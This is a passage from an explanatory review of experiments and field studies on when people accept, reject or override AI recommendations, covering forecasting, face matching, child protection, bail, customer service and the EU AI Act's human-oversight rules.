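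The approach also improved decisions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on science questions. At moments of low or high trust, accuracy was 67.8% with the adapted explanations and 58.4% without them. Each group had only 30 participants, and the model is small and old by current standards.

A working product would have to estimate how much its user trusted it. Srinivasan and Thomason relied on participants' own ratings of their trust, then tried five ways of estimating it from the participants' earlier decisions and the AI's record, such as its accuracy on the last five questions. None reliably detected when trust was low or high, and none scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, which is impossible in many jobs.

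### The label and the reasons

None of the experiments on opposing reasons, evaluative AI or questions isolates the effect of calling an explanation provisional. The two explanations of the boy's laryngitis differ in tone, but the counter-explanation also contains new reasons and names other illnesses. Evaluative AI removes the recommendation and adds evidence about the alternatives, while questions give the user an extra task. Experiments on disclaimers and hedges come closer because some changed only the wording, but they marked the answers as doubtful rather than the reasons behind them.

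A direct test would need four groups. Two would see the usual reasons for the AI's answer, and the other two would also see reasons against it. In each pair, one group would read that the explanation was a tentative case for them to test. If the advice were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the experiment could show whether this framing helps people tell right advice from wrong, makes them more cautious about all of it, or has no effect without the opposing reasons.

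## Letting users change or reject the advice

Giving users reasons to doubt an answer is of little use if they have to accept it anyway. One reason to allow overrides is that users may have information the system lacks, but the best-known experiments mainly tested whether control makes people more willing to use a system.

### Control and the willingness to use a model

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey documented the problem in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) and looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They asked people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 American high school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A student at the 70th percentile had done better than about 70% of test takers.

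Participants chose whether to use their own forecasts or a statistical model's for all 20 students, before seeing any of the model's forecasts. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average and used the same nine facts they had. They earned more if their forecasts were accurate. The researchers varied how much those who chose the model could alter its forecasts.

| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model: laboratory experiment | Chose the model: online experiment |
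|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on every forecast | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on every forecast | not tested | 68% |

About as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, even though a 2-percentile change can correct very little in a model that misses by 17.5 on average. People allowed to move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by 5.0 on average, and those allowed to move it by 2 moved it by 1.3. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the forecast, but not necessarily more of it.

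The effect also occurred with human forecasts. In a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people, some participants could use the forecasts of an earlier participant who had no special expertise. Letting them adjust those forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41%. For the algorithm's forecasts, the same option raised the share from 46% to 69%.

### Using the model more without judging it better

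In both experiments, people who could alter the model's forecasts had smaller errors than people who could not. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to more of these people using the model, and found no sign that these people were better forecasters.

In a later experiment with the same task, people who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, and people who used the model unaltered missed by 18.2. With those errors, raising the share of people using the model from 47% to 70%, as happened online, would reduce the average error by roughly 1.4 percentiles, even if nobody learned to spot a bad forecast. If the two errors were swapped, the same rise would increase the average error by the same amount.

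This is purely a blanket shift. Participants made one decision for all 20 students without seeing the advice, so they could separate good forecasts from bad ones only through their later adjustments.

The later experiment tested the adjustments more directly by randomly assigning 818 people to use the model's forecasts unaltered, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. In the first round of 10 forecasts, people who adjusted freely made significantly larger errors than those who had to use the model's forecasts unaltered. People with the 10-percentile limit did about as well as the unaltered model. Some participants may have caught some of the model's bigger mistakes, but their other changes cancelled or outweighed any gain.

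Participants then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for a second round.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model, unaltered | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

The small difference between the top two rows could be due to chance. People also chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The limit seems to have helped mainly by keeping people close to a model that performed better than they did.

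Using a model more does not always improve forecasts. An earlier working paper by Dietvorst and colleagues includes an experiment that is not in the main text of the published article. The experiment asked 1,040 people to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Among those who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 77% of those who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Some people who chose the model made its forecasts worse by changing them a lot, and those who rejected it even though they could change its forecasts were especially poor forecasters.

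None of these experiments tested whether people can correct a model using knowledge it lacks, because in the test-score task the model had the same facts as the participants. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that a tight limit on changes may do harm when forecasters have important information of their own, as professionals sometimes do.

### Confidence in a model that errs

Control over a model may also change how people react to its mistakes. In the working paper, people who had used the model unaltered became significantly less satisfied with their method and less confident in it after learning how far off the forecasts had been, but people who had been able to adjust the forecasts did not.

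This result is no longer in the main text of the published article. Participants were also looking at two alternative methods when they gave their second ratings, so the researchers could not tell whether the errors or the comparison with those methods had changed participants' minds.

The article still reports a related finding. When choosing a method for the second round, 30% of people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts chose to use the model unaltered, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it unaltered in the first round. Those who had been able to adjust the forecasts also rated the model's accuracy more highly relative to their own. But the other group had made no forecasts themselves in the first round, so they had received no feedback on their own errors. The researchers note that this may have left them with a higher opinion of their own judgement.

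There is therefore only weak evidence that giving people control makes them react less to errors. If the effect is real, it would help users who would otherwise abandon a good model after one bad forecast, but harm users whose model had become worse, because they would be slower to notice.

Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people often made the model's forecasts worse by adjusting them, but argue that allowing adjustments can still be worthwhile. Many outcomes, such as test scores, are hard to predict, so even the best model will make mistakes. People who reject an imperfect model usually rely on their own judgement instead, which is worse. Employers could make staff use the model unaltered, but the staff might resent this and press for a change. If people will accept the model once they can adjust it slightly, they can lose some accuracy through their adjustments and still do better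 than if they had rejected it.

This argument is sound as long as the model is better than its users and someone has checked that it is. A designer who has not checked could use the same small concession to get users to accept a poor model. The concession would also do little to correct the model's large errors, since a forecast that is off by 30 percentiles would still be off by at least 28 after a user moved it by 2.

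### Answering before seeing the advice

The option to override advice is less useful if users never form their own view. Someone who sees the AI's answer first may start from it and look only for reasons to agree, so some designers delay the advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such designs on decisions about nutrition. It calls them cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think before accepting an answer. One made people wait before the AI's suggestion appeared, another showed it only on request, and a third asked people for their own answer first. Taken together, the designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's recommendation did. There was also a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they trusted and liked it. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait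 called "need for cognition".

These results did much to make answering first a standard recommendation, but later evidence is less favourable. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared a one-step design, where people saw the AI's prediction immediately, with a two-step design, where they answered before seeing it and could then change their answer. In the study, 298 people imagined working in a university support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about four of them.

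The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high in the two-step group as in the one-step group. Overall agreement with the AI was also slightly higher in the two-step group, though this could be due to chance (p = .06). Since the overall figure includes the four wrong predictions, agreement with the right ones probably rose even less. That would be worse than an equal rise in agreement with right and wrong predictions, but the researchers did not test whether the effect differed between the two.

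This result is surprising because the two-step group spent longer on the task (16.4 minutes on average, compared with 13.8) and had already committed to an answer. They still switched to the AI's prediction in 35% of disagreements. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. The experiment included only four wrong AI predictions and did not reward accuracy, so it is too early to conclude that answering first generally increases over-reliance.

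Earlier comparisons had suggested the opposite. Spillner and colleagues describe a study by Fogliato and others in which veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often. In another study, by Green and Chen, people who answered first made better decisions than people who immediately saw the AI's advice with an explanation. Neither result shows that answering first made people better at telling good advice from bad.

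The order of steps can also change how explanations affect trust. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who saw explanations reported more trust in the two-step design (3.34 on a five-point scale) than in the one-step design (3.09). Without explanations, trust was about the same in both. The researchers suggest using the two-step design to study how people's judgement differs from the AI's, and perhaps the one-step design for the finished product.

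### Advice on request or only after a disagreement

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) separately examined two ways of delaying advice in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. This is harder to do with Buçinca and colleagues' results because they reported several designs together. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, as a border guard might when checking a passport. The AI was correct on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong, but not how often.

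In the first experiment, 80 people sometimes saw the AI's judgement next to the photographs and sometimes had to press a key to see it. They pressed it in only 26.5% of cases. When they did, they tended to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they had asked when they were unsure. When they didn't, they avoided some of the AI's errors but missed correct advice that would have helped. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs.

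In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's judgement but sometimes saw its score for how similar the two faces were only if they requested it. They requested the score more often when the AI was wrong (19.9% of cases) than when it was right (12.0%). But people who requested it became less likely to follow the AI even when it was right. They seem to have asked because they already doubted its judgement, and a single number gave them no reason to change their minds.

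In the third experiment, with 86 people, participants saw the AI's judgement only if it contradicted their first answer. The table compares this with showing the judgement from the start. The percentages and d′ values are calculated from the shares of decisions that Kokje and colleagues report.

| | Advice shown from the start | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI when it was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
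| Final answer matched the AI when it was wrong | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| Correct final answers | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| d′ | 2.13 | 2.03 |

People's final answers matched the AI's more often in the second design, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Since d′ was about the same, they seem to have become more inclined to agree with the AI without getting better at judging it. This slightly raised accuracy because the AI was usually right, but the difference was not significant. The AI was wrong on only three of the 40 pairs in each set, so the estimates for wrong advice are rough.

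For about a quarter of the AI's errors, the participant had made the same mistake alone, so no disagreement appeared to prompt a second look. A system that alerts users only when its answer differs from theirs can help them catch their own mistakes and some of the AI's, but not the mistakes they share.

When participants disagreed with the AI, they judged its advice fairly well, switching to its answer 59% of the time when it was right and 16% when it was wrong (d′ = 1.22). The average d′ in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets was much lower, at about 0.43, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The researchers could not calculate d′ for participants who saw the advice from the start, because those participants gave no first answer.

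Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. That fits the first two experiments better than the third, where people made fewer errors on pairs the AI had judged correctly. They point out that the better design depends on the setting. More scepticism may be worth the added under-reliance at passport control, but users lose more by ignoring an AI that is far more accurate than they are.

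### Why people may not use the option to refuse

Even when a user can refuse advice at no charge, working out a better answer takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets this out in a simple model. A person who trusts the AI can accept its answer or solve the problem alone, and accepts if

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the human are right, and λ is the cost of the effort. The formula follows if a right answer earns γ and a wrong one loses β. Suppose a right answer earns £10, a wrong one loses £10, and the effort feels like a cost of £4. The last term is then 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2, so someone who would be right 80% of the time alone will accept advice from an AI that is right only 60% of the time. They know the AI is less accurate, but the extra accuracy isn't worth the work to them.

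The paper proposes paying people a bonus for deciding independently. In the example, a £4 bonus would make up for the effort of doing so, and people would then choose whichever source was more likely to be right. A larger bonus would reward them for ignoring advice that was better than their own judgement. Even a bonus of the right size only changes how much better the AI has to be before people accept its answer, and they still have to know how likely the AI is to be right in each case.

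People can also decline to answer some questions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether they would do so. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

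The researchers chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants with access to the AI could ask for its answer in the first four experiments and saw it automatically in the last. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and their pay didn't change if they declined to answer.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
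|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, no money at stake | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b, no money at stake | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice), no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
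| 4 (automatic advice), money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every experiment, people with access to the AI almost never answered "I don't know". They answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers, or answers they could have worked out, in favour of the AI's wrong ones. They were also much more confident. In experiment 2, when no money was at stake, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 75.9 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

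Financial incentives helped a little. In experiment 2, they did not significantly change how often people declined to answer. The researchers then reminded participants of the payment rule before every question, and people with AI declined more often, with the rate rising from 2% to 8% in experiment 3 and from 1% to 7% in experiment 4. Participants who could choose whether to consult the AI also consulted it less often when money was at stake. In experiment 3, the average fell from 5.3 of the six questions to 4.5.

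Even with these changes, people's choices were far from the most profitable ones. Under the payment rule, answering a question makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In experiment 3, people with AI and money at stake answered 16% of questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 8%. That works out to a loss of about 36 cents over six questions, whereas they would have lost nothing by leaving every question blank.

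Marcoccia and colleagues expected access to AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it. Money made people somewhat more willing to decline whether or not they had AI, but the gap between the two groups remained large.

The experiments show that people may not refuse advice even when they are free to, but they can't show whether people tell good advice from bad, because almost all the advice was bad. If the AI had usually been right, replacing "I don't know" with its answer would have been an improvement. Participants also had no way to know how unreliable the AI was on these questions. The researchers tried some of the questions on more capable models, including GPT-5.5, and those models were often right on all but the hardest, so someone used to such models could reasonably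 have expected better advice. It remains untested whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily with a mostly accurate AI, and whether financial incentives would also make them reject its good answers.

### Confidence after rejecting advice

People who reject advice may feel less sure of their decisions afterwards. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School tested this with 440 people in an experiment published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports that each participant had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them. Participants then predicted how much the other player had given in return, rated their confidence in that prediction, saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, and made a final prediction.

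The researchers, not an AI analysing the conversation, set the estimate above or below each participant's own prediction, so everyone faced a disagreement. Participants were less confident after the advice than before it, and confidence fell further among those who rejected the advice and kept their own answer than among those who accepted it.

Everyone in the experiment received advice, so some of the fall in confidence might have happened anyway when people reconsidered their prediction. People also chose whether to reject the advice, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways that affected their confidence. Lower confidence is appropriate for someone who has rejected good advice, but someone who has rejected bad advice may lose confidence for no good reason and accept the advice next time. The experiment did not follow people long enough to show whether that happens.

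Soleimanof and Neufeld also compared people by how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Among those for whom it matched well, 48% of people with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of people with high confidence. Among those for whom it matched poorly, confidence made less difference to whether they took the advice. People who know when they are likely to be wrong can use an override more selectively, deferring on the cases they are unsure about. In this experiment, however, the advice was no better when they deferred than when they didn't.

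In the experiment that showed advice after a disagreement, Kokje and colleagues measured confidence only after the final decision. Participants were more confident when they had rightly rejected the AI's answer than when they had wrongly accepted or rejected it. But when they had corrected their own answer by accepting the AI's, they were no more confident than when they had made a mistake.

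## Whether overrides improve decisions at work

In the laboratory, people who changed a model's forecasts seldom improved them, but they had only the information the model had. People at work often have information the system lacks, and some of its mistakes are obvious to anyone who looks. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention automatic pricing that listed a textbook at $23 million. Another pricing error put thousands of products on sale for £0.01 each and cost many small vendors up to £100,000.

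*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests that judges may need the power to override an algorithm when its data contain errors or a case has unusual facts. Such an override helps only if the judge has information the algorithm lacks and can recognise when that information changes the answer.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 850 are right, and staff override 100 of them. The figures are invented.

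| How staff choose what to override | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Correct final decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 850 | – |
| At random | 15 | 85 | 780 | 0 |
| Twice as good as chance at finding errors | 30 | 70 | 810 | 0.55 |
| Four times as good as chance | 60 | 40 | 870 | 1.42 |

For yes-or-no decisions, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of the overridden recommendations are wrong. The same override rate of 10% can therefore lower accuracy to 78% or raise it to 87%, depending on which recommendations staff override. Staff who are twice as good as chance at picking out wrong recommendations still lower accuracy, because 70 of their 100 overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. This condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to find among more correct answers.

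### Information the system lacks

Supply-chain forecasters often adjust their software's output because they know about a coming promotion or a lost customer. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Robert Fildes and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it, probably because forecasters made large changes when they had solid information and small ones when they were tinkering. Raising a forecast was also less likely to help than lowering it, which suggests that forecasters were too optimistic.

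*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants at a car spare parts retailer significantly reduced profitability overall when they overrode the software's decisions. But the merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. Newer products have a shorter sales history for software to learn from, so a merchant's own knowledge may matter more.

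An algorithm that outperforms manual pricing on average may still set some wrong prices that a manager could correct, so its average advantage does not settle whether people should be able to override it. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports that algorithmic pricing increased profit by 6% compared with manual pricing in tests covering 6.2 million articles at the fashion retailer Zalando. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that Zalando's managers can still override the prices that algorithms set.

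The best evidence that people can add something comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in one American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could look up an algorithm's score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The algorithm calculated the score from past records that the workers could already see. The teams consulted the score in at least 73% of these decisions and were free to ignore it.

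Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about as many families as before. The workers investigated more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health, rather than simply investigating more children with high scores. Their notes suggest the tool led them to talk more about family structure and recent changes at home, which the score did not capture. Grimon and Mills think the tool saved the workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation.

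Grimon and Mills concluded that workers with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They estimated this from the data they had, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm made the decisions. The estimate depends on more assumptions than the randomised comparison of workers with and without the tool.

A natural experiment at another child-protection agency, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tested more directly whether workers could catch errors. A technical fault had caused the agency's software to display some wrong risk scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though they could not see the correct one. Their overrides were therefore somewhat selective, which general distrust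 of the software would not explain.

### Taking over from an AI agent

Some newer systems act without waiting for a person to approve each step, so overriding them means taking over partway through. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied this in customer service on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Their randomised field experiment in August 2024 involved 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Workers in one group supervised an AI agent that handled standard problems while they dealt with other customers themselves. The other group handled every chat without the agent.

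In chats the agent was allowed to handle, using it cut the average length by 16.8% and lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were about as likely as before to contact the company again within seven days, which suggests that the agent and its supervisors solved about as many problems.

A monitoring algorithm could hand a chat to the worker if the agent couldn't handle it or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in on their own initiative. The table compares each kind of chat with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

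| Why the worker took over | Share of supervised chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected a technical problem | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm detected frustration | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Worker decided to step in | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
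| No takeover | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

Workers could rescue chats that had gone wrong for technical reasons, though this took extra time. They did much worse when they took over after the algorithm had detected frustration. By then the chat was usually well advanced, and they replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that these workers saw little hope of saving the conversation. Workers who stepped in unprompted usually did so earlier, and made about as much effort as those dealing with technical problems.

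The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker, but this cannot fully account for what happened during the chat. One group consists of customers who became frustrated, while many in its comparison group stayed calm, so part of the fall in ratings would probably have appeared however well the workers intervened. The agent also dates from 2024, and current agents are much more capable.

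### Differences between people

Some people are much better than others at deciding when to override an algorithm, and an average can hide these differences. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examined bail decisions in an American city where judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

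*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm. Giving a model more information about the cases improved its predictions of these judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the weaker judges' decisions. The better judges may therefore have been better at picking out the details that matter, though the review calls the evidence suggestive because the study included so few judges.

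Hiring managers also did badly when they overrode test results. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, studied 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often passed over applicants with better test results ended up with employees who left sooner. If the managers had mostly been acting on useful private knowledge, the applicants they chose as exceptions should have stayed at least as long.

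Radiologists have struggled to combine their own judgement with an AI's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. A newer mathematical model from MIT addresses the second mistake. According to *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), even a very capable assistant will not improve a person's accuracy if the person doesn't realise that it is repeating what they already know. For example, if a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate signs of disease would be.

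### Productive overrides

Some overrides correct the AI, and a 2026 paper on screening ideas for new ventures calls these "productive overrides". *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes them as cases where people recognize that a recommendation is flawed and choose not to follow it.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reported an experiment in a 2025 conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. It involved 228 evaluators, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers, according to Lane's seminar abstract, *The Explainable Edge for Subjective Evaluations?*. The evaluators screened 48 entries to a global health competition and made 3,002 decisions. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendations, and a third saw the recommendations with a written rationale for each.

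Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. Both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone. Evaluators who saw written rationales complied more often than those who saw only the recommendations, but their decisions were no better. The 2026 paper, as Wright quotes it, concludes that rationales suppress productive overrides "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The study judged decisions against the view of an independent expert panel, so some "mistakes" may have been sound decisions about ideas that the panel underrated.

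*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that when participants saw explanations of an AI's suggestions, they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. However, they did not accept significantly more suggestions.

Doctors in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) were more selective. After they reviewed an AI's suggestions, their plans for patients followed 70.0% of evidence-based recommendations, a higher share than before, and very few of their edits made a plan worse. They often left out suggestions, and they used the AI most for hospital and specialist cases outside their usual work. Leaving out a suggestion can be sensible even when a guideline supports it, because a language model can list every possible test without the limits of cost and time that a doctor has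 to consider.

### Blame, workload and pay

People may also follow or reject advice for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out that a recommendation can become a default, and that departing from it can have bad consequences for the decision-maker. A judge may hesitate to release someone the algorithm has labelled high-risk, for fear of having to answer for it later. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision.

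A wish to look competent can lead people to override good advice. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI's recommendations were 85% accurate, but concern about their image made them follow the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their performance fell by 2.7 points. These two figures are consistent if the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. Each substitution would then lower expected accuracy by 60 points, and 4.5% of 60 points is 2.7 points.

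Pay can change which recommendations people question. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted who would default. They overrode its profit-maximising recommendation more often when an explanation revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. A bank that counted only lost profit would record overrides made for fairness as errors, even if the lenders gave up the profit deliberately.

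Overriding an AI for the sake of fairness does not guarantee a fairer result. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested explanations for an AI that read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted words related to gender, but the explanations made their decisions neither more accurate nor fairer.

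Heavy workloads can lead to too many overrides or too few. *SimClinician* (2025) cites earlier research in which doctors under mental strain were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice, to preserve their autonomy. Overworked staff can also save time by accepting everything. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Qi and Wang present a mathematical model of workers who divide limited time among projects. Workers who overrate the AI spend too little time on each project, and over some range a more capable AI can then reduce what the firm achieves. Workers who underrate it spend too much time on each project, so the firm gains more slowly from better AI.

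Better AI can also make oversight more expensive. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on AI that fails rarely but unpredictably. If an AI makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, a worker who never checks will usually look as good as a colleague who checks everything, so a firm may have to pay a lot to keep people checking. On Taobao, workers' pay for the standard chats depended only on how many they completed, while pay for other chats also depended on quality. The standard pay scheme gave supervisors little financial reason to spend time fixing a bad conversation, though the experiment did not test other schemes.

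### Reasons, limits and second opinions

An organisation can require a reason for every override, limit how far a person may change the output, or send disagreements to someone else. None of these field studies compares the three designs, but they suggest how each might fail.

Overriding takes more effort when staff must give a reason. In the earlier example, staff who are four times as good as chance make 60 productive overrides and 40 harmful ones, a net gain of 20 correct decisions. If the requirement halves both numbers, the gain falls to 10. If it mostly discourages overrides that staff cannot justify, leaving 50 productive and 10 harmful ones, the gain rises to 40. A ten-minute form could easily discourage productive overrides, because busy workers with good information have to fill it in too.

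Limits on the size of overrides suit people who know no more than the model, such as the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' test-score experiments. But a limit would have been a poor choice for the supply-chain forecasters, because it would have blocked their large, helpful adjustments and allowed their small, harmful ones. The spare-parts retailer might do better to restrict overrides only for products whose sales are not growing.

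Sending cases to another person works only if the right cases reach them. MIT Solve, which runs the competition that Lane and colleagues studied, later deployed a screening tool. *Did AI Get It Right?*, by MIT Solve, explains that the tool sorts applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review", and a member of staff decides the last group. This directs human effort to doubtful cases, but by itself it would miss an application that the tool confidently failed by mistake. If a second person reviews only the cases where the first disagreed with the tool, nobody reviews the tool's errors that the first person accepted. The child-protection teams discussed every case together, and the tool improved fairness more in larger teams. Grimon and Mills think the group setting may have contributed to their results, but they did not assign workers to teams at random.

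Another option is to change advice that people are likely to reject. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes how researchers did this in Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommends a box size for each order. They changed the recommendation for orders where workers were more than 50% likely to overrule it. Workers then overruled the advice 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%. The faster packing matters more than the lower override rate, which could also have fallen if workers had simply stopped questioning the advice.

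Logging overrides can help an organisation find such cases. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) notes that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Hospitals usually treat this as a sign that the alerts have failed, but the paper argues that each override is useful evidence, because an expert has looked at a particular patient and preferred a different action, and that developers could train clinical AI on these choices. Such training is reasonable if the clinicians are usually right, but if they resemble most of the bail judges, the AI would learn their mistakes. A log therefore needs to record the recommendation, the final decision, the reason and, where possible, what happened to the patient.

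A log with almost no overrides is also ambiguous, because the AI may be excellent or staff may feel unable to challenge it. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* recommends protecting staff from social repercussions when they override the AI, and using the records to check whether they have any real authority to do so.

### Human oversight in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including some used for hiring, credit and border control, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stop it, and decide in any situation to "disregard, override or reverse the output". The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on an output automatically. For most systems that identify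 people remotely by their biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

As adopted in 2024, the Act required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the deadline to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

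Article 14 gives people the power to override, but does not require evidence that their overrides improve decisions. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and shifts responsibility for failures onto the staff who operate them. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both.

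The bail study supports Green's doubts about people's abilities. A defender of oversight can reply that the results depend on the setting, since workers in the child-protection trial had relevant information of their own and knew what the score was based on. Article 14 also requires that overseers understand the system, not just that they can reject its advice, and a separate article requires organisations to give them training and authority. But the bail judges had training and authority, and most still did worse than the algorithm they overrode. The child-protection trial counters the claim that oversight cannot work, but it also supports Green's proposal, because a trial was needed to show that oversight worked there.

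## Learning from observed outcomes

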